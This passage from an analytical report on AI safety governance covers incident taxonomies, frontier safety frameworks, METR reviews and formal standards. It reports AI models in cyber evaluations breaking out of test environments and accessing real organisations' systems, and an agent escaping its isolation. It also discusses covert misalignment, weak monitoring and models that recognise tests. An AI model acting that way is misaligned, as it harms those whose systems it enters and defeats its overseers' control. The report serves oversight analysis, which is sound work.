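where p is the share of cases on which two people agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 70% of cases and chance would produce 50%, κ is 0.4. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research classified the same ten incidents. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.31 for severity of harm and 0.56 for risk level under the EU's AI Act. The sample was very small, but the severity score came from 100 separate ratings, because the reviewers rated ten types of harm for each incident. A chart of "severe" AI incidents could look quite different if another expert had rated them.

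Other studies have found better agreement. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three people who had helped write a taxonomy of AI security incidents used it to label five cases, with agreement scores from 0.65 to 0.78. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers classified failures in a service that runs AI models and reached a kappa of 0.89. They chose from only four main causes and used a rulebook they had revised after a trial.

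They also worked with incidents from a live service, while outsiders often have only news reports. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022) warns that such reports may contain too little technical detail to identify a failure's cause, and suggests that people classifying incidents also consult experts and similar past incidents. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from missing facts, which a better taxonomy would not supply.

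The MIT tracker uses a language model to classify incidents because there are too many for people to read. In the pilot, four of the eight models tested agreed with the reviewers' final decisions on EU risk level less often than expected by chance. After the researchers clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the final decisions at least as well as the human reviewers had agreed with each other on all five classification schemes. But the researchers had tuned the instructions on the same ten incidents they used for testing, so the model may do worse on new ones.

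One advantage of using the same model to classify every incident is consistency. Opus 4.6 gave the same answer about 94% of the time when it classified an incident repeatedly. If its errors stay much the same from year to year, a rise in one category could be real even if the totals are wrong.

### Did the lists have a category for the incidents of 2026?

Incidents can be classified and counted only after someone finds them. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face during an evaluation, as Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.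 The exercises required the models to find information that testers had hidden on another machine or network, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first search had missed.

These incidents can test a common objection to taxonomies, that a list of known failures draws attention away from new ones. Besides the lists already described, MLCommons had drafted requirements for agents. McGregor, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1*, call an agent "Bounded" if it will not act outside its intended task.

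| List | Closest category | Fit with the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository | AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals; dangerous capabilities | Good for the models' abilities; their goals are open to dispute |
| Microsoft's agent failures | Insufficient isolation | Close, for the failure to contain the models |
| OWASP Top 10 for agents | Rogue Agents | Partial; covers agents that exceed their authorised scope |
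| MLCommons draft for agents | Bounded | Close, but still a prototype |
| MITRE ATLAS | Escape to Host | Partial; describes a step in an attacker's plan |
| NIST | None | Covers attacks on AI systems, not by them |
| AILuminate | None | Judges what a chatbot writes, not what an agent does |

Five of the seven had a plausible category before OpenAI's disclosure, though ATLAS had added "Escape to Host" only in February, according to the web page *MITRE Corporation*. So the objection is mostly wrong about the names. But matching a category to an incident afterwards is easy, and a category as broad as "dangerous capabilities" would fit many incidents. A fairer test would be to give the lists to engineers who hadn't heard of the incidents, ask them to design a test environment, and see whether they sealed it off more carefully than engineers without the lists.

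The objection is stronger against lists of attacks. ATLAS and NIST assume that someone hostile is attacking or misusing an AI system, but here the testers themselves had set the models to hacking. Existing frameworks also concentrate on products already in use. Slattery and colleagues found that 62% of the risks they coded arise after deployment and only 13% before it.

Having the right category did not prevent the incidents. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic wrote that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. An engineer could have known the term "insufficient isolation" and still not checked whether the environment was sealed. The MLCommons draft might not have prompted that check either. It tests whether an agent stays within its task only after the agent has shown it can do the task, and it prioritises tasks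 for which products are close to market. Its first results covered tasks such as booking flights and managing a vending machine.

The choice of category still affects who has to fix the problem. A failure of isolation is the responsibility of the engineers who build test environments, but if the models knowingly went beyond what they were allowed to do, the people who train them are also responsible. Anthropic said it did not believe the incidents were "operational issues alone". The MIT AI Risk Repository allows a risk to belong to several domains, but in the tracker's pilot the models had to choose one domain for each incident, which would have left out half of this explanation. The repository suggests that models could instead score how relevant each category is.

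Developers can also look for failures before choosing the categories. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024) describes asking red teamers to create their own categories as they test a model, then standardising those categories afterwards. This makes results harder to compare at first, but testers don't have to fit new failures into existing categories.

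## What do frontier safety frameworks commit developers to, and have they held?

A taxonomy names dangers, and a frontier safety framework adds the developer's promise to act when they appear. The leading developers have mostly tested and reported as they promised, and some have added expensive safeguards when a model came close to a threshold. But the promise to stop has weakened. Anthropic now makes it depend largely on what its competitors do, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have allowed themselves similar flexibility. It is also hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. In November 2026, an outside evaluator thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed one.

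### From threat to safeguard

A framework works as a chain of if-then commitments. For biological weapons, it might run as follows:

1. The developer describes a way in which a model could cause severe harm (a threat model). For instance, someone with an undergraduate science degree might use a chatbot to make a known pathogen.
2. It sets a capability threshold, the point at which the model would give such a person significant help.
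3. It evaluates the model, for example with expert-written questions about laboratory work, or a trial comparing novices who have the model with novices who don't.
4. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, such as filters that block dangerous answers and security that stops thieves from copying the model.
5. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer delays the release or halts development.

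OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release for a model at the "High" threshold, and even during development for a model at the "Critical" threshold, because someone could steal a dangerous model that the company never releases. If-then commitments are appealing because a company can agree to a demanding safeguard before it knows whether it will need it. People who doubt that models will become dangerous can agree too, since they expect never to need the safeguard.

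The developer also needs a safety margin, because a model may improve between tests. Anthropic's first policy called for testing whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold, with a sixfold buffer below the threshold. A model that would stay below the threshold with six times the effective compute would still be below it when the next test came due at four times. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that its techniques could not confidently predict this, and it dropped the sixfold figure.

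### How the format spread

METR introduced the idea of frontier safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul the same month, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise to publish a framework. Four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) could compare only three detailed policies. The 2025 update covers 12.

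| Element | Policies with it, of 12 | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | None |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| Procedure for updating the policy | 12 | None |
| Security for the model's weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
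| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Testing for the model's full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

Every company reserved the right to update its policy, but a third of them set no conditions for halting development. The least common element was testing for a model's full abilities, even though the other steps depend on it. A careless test can make a model appear to be below a threshold it has already passed.

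METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an online index, covers the other eight signatories. Six had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. A company without a framework can start from METR's 2025 template, which has example wording and blanks to fill in. California and the European Union now expect large developers to have a framework, so developers will probably publish more of them.

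METR's count records whether an element is present, not how demanding it is. Thresholds for biological weapons, for example, use different baselines. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, while Meta asks whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, Meta could argue that its own model doesn't meet this threshold, but OpenAI's assessment would not change because its baseline is fixed at 2021.

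### One threshold in Anthropic's policy

The threshold for automated research in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, shows how difficult the chain is to apply. The threat is that AI will take over AI development, which could speed up progress so much that other dangers, including weapons, arrive before anyone is ready for them.

A model can reach the threshold in two ways. It could be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times their cost. Or AI progress could speed up dramatically, which Anthropic defines as a doubling of the rate at which overall capabilities improve. If G₀ is the yearly growth in effective compute without much help from AI, and G is the growth with it, the rate has risen by a factor of

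r = ln G / ln G₀,

and the threshold is r = 2. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, so G₀ = 9. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, so G must reach 9 × 9, or 81. Growth of 27 would be only one and a half times the normal rate. Doubling the researchers' productivity might not be enough either, because twice the input doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

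A doubling of the rate counts only if automation plausibly caused a substantial part of it, rather than more staff or chips, and the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration. Anthropic must also compare the new rate with the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models, excluding periods when AI contributed significantly to research.

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report setting out its evidence. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate, with no fixed test to apply. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), even the best of Anthropic's task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the results to be informative.

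The policy has two columns of safeguards for a model that crosses the threshold. One is Anthropic's plan for itself, which is mostly a list of tasks. Anthropic will complete ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for threats, test its models for hidden goals, and build an internal team that finds more jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to look for them. The other column describes what Anthropic thinks every developer should be able to show with a convincing argument, which is that attackers backed by a leading state could not misuse or steal the model, that no insider, including the chief executive, could misuse it, and that the model has no dangerous goals.

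If Anthropic crosses the threshold and can't make that argument, it must delay development and deployment in two cases. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can argue that the risk is contained, and Anthropic falls short of their standard. The policy does not require a delay if one competitor is close behind with weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. If it justifies going ahead mainly by comparing its risks with its competitors', it needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's public mission.

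### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this policy on 24 February. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms for regulation, Anthropic moved from a performance-based rule, which requires a result, towards a management-based one, which requires plans and reports.

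Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. A single company could not implement some of the safeguards Anthropic had expected to need, and the research organisation RAND considers the highest security level it has defined, meant to stop the most capable states, "currently not possible". The thresholds were ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic then supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

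All three rest on a collective-action argument. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do useful safety research. The argument is coherent, but every leading developer can use it. If they all do, none of them pauses, even if each would prefer that they all pause. Anthropic responds with commitments that apply when competitors are careful too. These depend on evidence about rivals' models and safeguards, which rivals mostly keep secret.

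Critics think Anthropic weakened its commitments once they became burdensome, and the timing of the changes gives them some support. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, after missing a deadline by three days. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. On 14 May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of threats that its next security standard had to stop, and eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. On 10 February 2026 it wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher, which was then a threshold. The complete rewrite came two weeks later, and version 3.4 has no such threshold. The July 2026 revision of the automated-research threshold took effect a week before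 Anthropic assessed its models for the August Risk Report.

Anthropic explained each change, and some of the explanations are convincing. Rushed evaluations are worse than slightly late ones. The entry-level threshold had required a case that the model would not pursue harmful goals of its own, and Anthropic still has to make a similar case under a separate heading. A company may also find a rule's flaws only when it has to apply it, which would also explain the timing of the changes. But the changes since 2024 that loosened the policy affected when Anthropic would have to stop or spend more on security, while those that tightened it mostly concerned reporting and outside review.

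*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, whose writer worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, says that published standards were meant to make it embarrassing for a company to fall short, so that it would hurry to get its safeguards ready. They were never meant to be ironclad commitments. The pressure worked to some extent. Anthropic says that needing to comply led it to build better filters against weapons questions. But embarrassment is a weaker motive when a company can revise the standard before falling short of it.

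### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had qualified their own promises before Anthropic did. In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would have to confirm first that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them too.

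The companies also disagree about which dangers to track. OpenAI's first framework included persuasion, but version 2 covered only biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, released five months later, added harmful manipulation and expanded its treatment of misalignment. It also extended safety reviews to some large-scale uses of models inside the company, where a model that automates research could do harm without being released. In May 2026 OpenAI promised to rate each new model in four areas, returning to manipulation and adding loss of control.

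### Scoring the frameworks

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria for grading these documents, including whether a framework would work if the company followed it, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders can assess both. Graders mark the framework from A to F on each criterion.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill. The criteria covered identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing the process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices found in the twelve frameworks would have scored 52%. Almost none of the companies stated in numbers how much risk they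 would accept, said at what level of AI capability they would pause, or searched systematically for unknown risks.

A nuclear operator can state tolerable risk as a probability of an accident per year because engineers can estimate that probability. AI developers have no comparable method, so a number in their frameworks might be precise but meaningless. But the 52% figure is harder to excuse, because each practice it counts was already in use somewhere in the industry. The scores predate Anthropic's rewrite and measure only the text of the frameworks, not what the companies do.

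### What developers have done

The release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is probably the best example of a framework changing behaviour. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, including classifiers, which are separate models that block dangerous questions and answers. These classifiers have real drawbacks, since they use computing power and sometimes block harmless requests. OpenAI has likewise applied stronger safeguards to models that it treats as highly capable in biology or cybersecurity.

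The safeguards have not always worked as the companies described. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had previously missed, and changed its past assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. The section titles in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* point to other lapses, including AI agents that ran unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources, and a production training run that included direct training on misaligned behaviour. In 2024, Anthropic had reported smaller failings. Besides the late evaluations, some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step.

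Nearly all of this comes from Anthropic's own disclosures. A company that reported nothing would look better, so the number of known lapses is a poor way to compare developers.

Missed deadlines and missing documents are the easiest failures for outsiders to detect. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months, but didn't release it until August. That month, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments by publishing safety information about Gemini 2.5 Pro late. Google said it was meeting its commitments. The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI's missing risk tiers also concerned a lapse that outsiders could easily see. The gap in Anthropic's classifiers would have been harder for them to notice.

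One report, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), also describes a developer pausing. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from the isolated environment meant to contain it. If so, a developer can pause despite competition, though an incident caused this pause, not a test result that crossed a published threshold.

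### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Much now depends on whether outsiders can judge a developer's reasoning. METR has assessed the reasoning in several of Anthropic's reports. In May 2026 it concluded that the February Risk Report did not adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low.

The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August. Its section on misalignment resembles a safety case, with eight main claims. Among other things, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if some misalignment existed. It rated the overall risk as low, up from very low in February.

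In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did.

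This relies mostly on the claim about abilities, which is the part most likely to fail as models improve. The template for cyberattacks had the same weakness. Agreement on the rating can also hide disagreement about the reasons, and readers who saw only the "low" rating would have missed the more useful finding.

Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of their review or removed any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR's conclusions did not change while Anthropic checked the text. So the criticism is credible, but a reviewer whose work the company can block has much less power than the boiler inspector, who could keep a boiler out of service.

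METR had much more access for its next assessment. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low. But METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers can check little of the reasoning because, as the evaluators say in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. They add that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to read it.

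The same day, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier. This may not be the doubling described in the policy, which compares progress with what it would be without significant help from AI, rather than with the previous year, and also depends on what caused the acceleration. A threshold with this many conditions can sensibly describe what Anthropic fears and still fail to warn people when it happens.

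### Could developers agree on a number?

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed common limits on AI models, which would be much easier to measure. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the proposal, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. On 30 November the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the president, Greg Brockman, expanded on it. Developers would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and each would have to show adequate safeguards before passing the next limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman argued that shared rules would stop cautious companies from falling behind, the same problem that led Anthropic to rewrite its policy.

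Their suggested measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A model reads a text in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next one. For a text of N tokens, the loss is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e^L. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. If it improved to one in two, its perplexity would be 2.

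Perplexity avoids some of the problems with capability thresholds. Developers already calculate it, it changes fairly smoothly, and it doesn't saturate as quickly as a test with a fixed number of questions. But to share a limit, developers would have to measure perplexity on the same text, because the same model predicts some texts much better than others. OpenAI's published figures were measured on its own code, which other companies can't use to test their models.

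Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text, but he objects to using it as a limit. He argues that loss misses much of what makes models capable because it doesn't account for the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. He also says it is easy to game. A limit on loss, he adds, would push developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, whose results loss doesn't measure.

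The last objection is the most serious, because limiting perplexity could make it a worse measure of what models can do. After a few years under such a limit, two models with the same perplexity would probably differ greatly in their ability to attack a computer network. Developers could add other measurements, as Pachocki also suggested. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. These relate more directly to the danger that the automated-research threshold describes, but companies would have to agree on how to measure them.

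Even a perfect measure of ability would show only whether a model had reached a limit. A developer could go beyond the limit once it showed that people could still understand and monitor its models, and METR's reviews suggest that this is difficult to judge. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen to those that broke it.

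## How do formal standards and laws fix AI safety practice?

In older industries, a recognised body sets limits in a formal standard, independent auditors check companies against it, and a law or contract obliges companies to follow it. AI has only parts of this system so far. A company can get a certificate for the way it manages AI, but there is no widely accepted certificate that a model is safe enough. The European Union has postponed its rules for high-risk AI, largely because the standards behind them were late. California requires the biggest developers to write and follow their own rules. Government institutes have produced advice much faster, but following it is voluntary.

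### How a standard comes about

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) bring together national standards bodies from most of the world. Work on a standard usually starts with a request, and ANSI's *Preparing for Quantum* (2026) describes a current example from outside AI. Companies wanted common rules for replacing a system's encryption quickly, so ANSI, which represents the United States at ISO, invited interested Americans to give their views.

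At ISO, national bodies vote on whether to take up a proposal. If they accept it, a working group of experts writes a draft, and the responsible committee comments on it until its members broadly agree. The national bodies then vote on the draft. It passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members approve and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. ISO estimates that a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. The experts are mostly volunteers whose employers pay for their time, so large companies tend to send more experts than universities or charities.

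Private certification bodies, not ISO itself, certify companies against ISO standards, and a national accreditation body checks the certifiers. For a management-system standard, the auditor reads the company's documents, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether the company does what the documents describe. A certificate typically lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

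A standard is voluntary unless legislators write it into law, as American states did with the boiler code, or buyers require certification in their contracts. Under European law, a company that follows an approved standard can be presumed to comply with the legislation it supports. A court can also treat a standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

Agencies that write guidance alone can skip the votes. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces a draft guide to evaluating how much AI ("SI", for super intelligence) adds to what people can do. NIST released the draft on 24 November and will accept comments for 90 days, until 22 February. Even on this quicker route, the comment period is longer than the 75 days between OpenAI's system cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2.

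### A target failure rate or a managed process

IEC 61508, which the IEC first published in 1998, is the basic standard for functional safety. This is the part of safety that depends on equipment, such as an automatic shut-off valve, working when someone needs it. Engineers estimate how often a dangerous situation will arise and how often they could tolerate an accident. The equipment may then fail with a probability of at most

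P = tolerable accidents per year / dangerous situations per year.

Suppose the pressure in a tank rises dangerously once in ten years, and the operator can tolerate a burst once in 20,000 years. The valve may then fail in at most 0.00005 / 0.1 = 0.0005 of emergencies, or one in 2,000. That puts it at level 3 of the standard's four safety integrity levels.

| Safety integrity level | Permitted chance of failing when needed | Failure-free trials needed to show it |
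|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | About 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

The last column comes from a statistical calculation, not from the standard. If equipment fails with probability p, it will pass n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. That falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, so after 3,000 successes in a row an engineer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. Engineers seldom run so many trials, and instead calculate the rate from records of how often valves, sensors and switches of the same type have failed.

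This method is hard to apply even to ordinary software, because software doesn't wear out. A programming mistake produces the same failure whenever the same conditions occur, and a new program has no failure records. The standard therefore lists development methods for software instead of setting a failure rate, and recommends more demanding methods at higher levels. At level 2 and above, the 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults.

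ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, requires a company to adopt an AI policy, make people responsible for it, assess risks and effects on the public, choose controls, audit itself and correct what it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and a company can leave out any of them if it gives a reason. The standard sets no target rates, so two companies could hold the same certificate even though one accepts ten times as many harmful answers from its chatbot as the other. When Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, outsiders learned that an auditor had examined how the company managed AI, but nothing about how Claude had performed in safety tests.

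Some evidence suggests that standards of this type can still change results. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 American facilities subject to clean-air law. Facilities certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, reduced their emissions more than the others, even after the researchers allowed for earlier performance. But AI companies cannot measure the risk their models pose as directly as a factory manager can measure emissions to see whether a new procedure helped. Their managers could therefore follow ISO/IEC 42001 faithfully and improve the wrong things.

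### Why a learned system has no agreed failure rate

Running 30,000 test conversations with a chatbot is cheap, but the calculation only works if the conversations resemble real use. Unlike the pressure on a tank's valve, people who attack AI systems search for weaknesses. A harmful request that succeeds once in 10,000 random wordings can succeed nearly every time after someone finds the right wording and posts it online.

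Engineers also need to agree on what counts as a failure. This is easy for a valve, which either opens or stays shut, but the two reviewers in the MIT incident pilot often disagreed about how severe a harm was. Retraining a model also creates a new system, whose failure rate may differ from the old one's. If the model can recognise a test and behave differently, even a very large number of successful tests is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

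To earn the top grade on the AILuminate benchmark, a model must break the rules in fewer than 0.1% of its replies. The same figure, 1 in 1,000, is the least demanding failure rate at level 3 of IEC 61508. Comparing the two can mislead, because the AILuminate figure applies to prompts that MLCommons wrote, not to the requests a product will receive. The models tested also did worse against jailbreaks.

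In 2024 ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety that sorts AI components into three classes. Engineers can assess the first class with existing functional-safety standards. They need additional methods for the second, and no known methods are sufficient for the third. The report describes the problem usefully but does not supply the missing failure rates.

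Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by keeping the learned part out of the safety function. A factory robot might use a neural network to find parts on a conveyor, while a simple conventional circuit stops the arm whenever a person steps too close. The circuit can meet a target failure rate however badly the network performs. This works where a simple physical limit prevents the harm, but no such circuit can detect wrong medical advice from a chatbot.

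### Choi on NIST and reasonable care

Without a target rate, a court might look to NIST's guidance to decide whether an AI company was careless. Legislators have already encouraged courts to do this in cybersecurity cases. A 2018 Ohio law gives a business a defence against lawsuits over data breaches if its written security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives some companies a defence if they find their own violations and substantially follow NIST's AI guidance.

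In *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, Bryan Choi (2025), who teaches law and computer science at Ohio State University, argues that this faith is misplaced. He points out that a conventional standard makes practice uniform, whereas NIST's recent frameworks for cybersecurity, software development and AI have no fixed measures or required results, so companies that work in very different ways can all claim to follow them. The AI framework, for example, asks organisations to govern, map, measure and manage their risks, but lets them decide how much risk is too much.

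A 1965 law required NIST to develop uniform technical standards for the federal government's data processing. In the first ten years, NIST spent nearly four-fifths of its directly appropriated funds on this work and published 27 standards, most of them on simple matters such as punch cards and codes for counties. A standard took three years on average, or five if NIST worked with an outside industry group. NIST published 97 more between 1976 and 1986, but their subjects were still close to the priorities it had chosen in 1969. Congress later cut back NIST's role, and NIST has since withdrawn nearly all of these standards.

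The first version of Choi (2024) explains the decline with three examples. NIST's standards for programming languages could not keep up with private companies. Its attempts to standardise the whole software development process became less valuable as the task grew more complex. Its encryption standards succeeded because each had a narrow purpose. The three encryption standards NIST released in August 2024, which are designed to withstand quantum computers, fit this pattern.

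A shortage of money may also explain NIST's record. By 1977 government auditors had issued a dozen reports saying that it lacked the funds and staff to do the job, so a well-funded agency might have achieved more. Although more money would have sped up drafting, it would not have given NIST a way to measure whether a complex program is safe.

Choi concludes that there may be no single standard of reasonable care for software. He advises legislators to accept a mixture of self-governance and varied practice, and notes that laws adopting NIST's frameworks already do this implicitly. This makes cases hard for courts to decide. Suppose an AI agent deletes a hospital's records, and the developer proves that it had a policy, listed the risks, measured some of them and decided to go ahead. The developer has shown that it followed a process, but the judge still has to decide whether a careful developer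 would have let the agent delete records at all.

The argument is strongest against laws like Ohio's, which give companies a defence if they follow a framework, because a company can then escape liability by satisfying a vague text. It is weaker against using standards as evidence. American courts have long treated common practice in an industry as relevant but not decisive. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, judges held tugboat owners liable for having no working radios to receive storm warnings, although few other owners supplied them. A court can use AI guidance in the same way. Specific guidance will help more, because a court can establish whether an agent's credentials expired after its task without having to decide whether a company "managed" its risks, which is a matter of opinion.

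### Europe's late standards

The EU's AI Act depends on standards by design. It lists high-risk uses of AI, such as choosing between job applicants, and states in general terms what systems for these uses must achieve, including an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are responsible for turning such phrases into testable requirements. Once the European Commission accepts a standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a company following the standard complies with the parts of the Act that the standard covers.

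In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver these standards by the end of April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In October 2025 they shortened their procedure so that a draft that passed its first vote could go to publication without a second vote. They could not simply copy ISO/IEC 42001, because it starts from an organisation's own objectives, while the Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and rights from the risks of a particular product.

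Legislators postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk duties. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the Digital Omnibus, which amends the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of those duties were due to begin. Duties for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and education now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for AI built into products with their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices, start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

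Companies fairly complained that they would have had to guess what "appropriate" meant and might have had to rebuild their systems when the standards came out. Small companies without specialist lawyers would have found this hardest. But the Act never made the standards compulsory, so a company could have shown by other means that it met the requirements. The Commission could also have written substitute specifications itself. The postponement delays the Act's protection for people such as job applicants whom an AI system wrongly rejects. It also sets an awkward precedent, because many of the experts writing the standards work for companies that gain time when the standards are late.

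### A code of practice in the meantime

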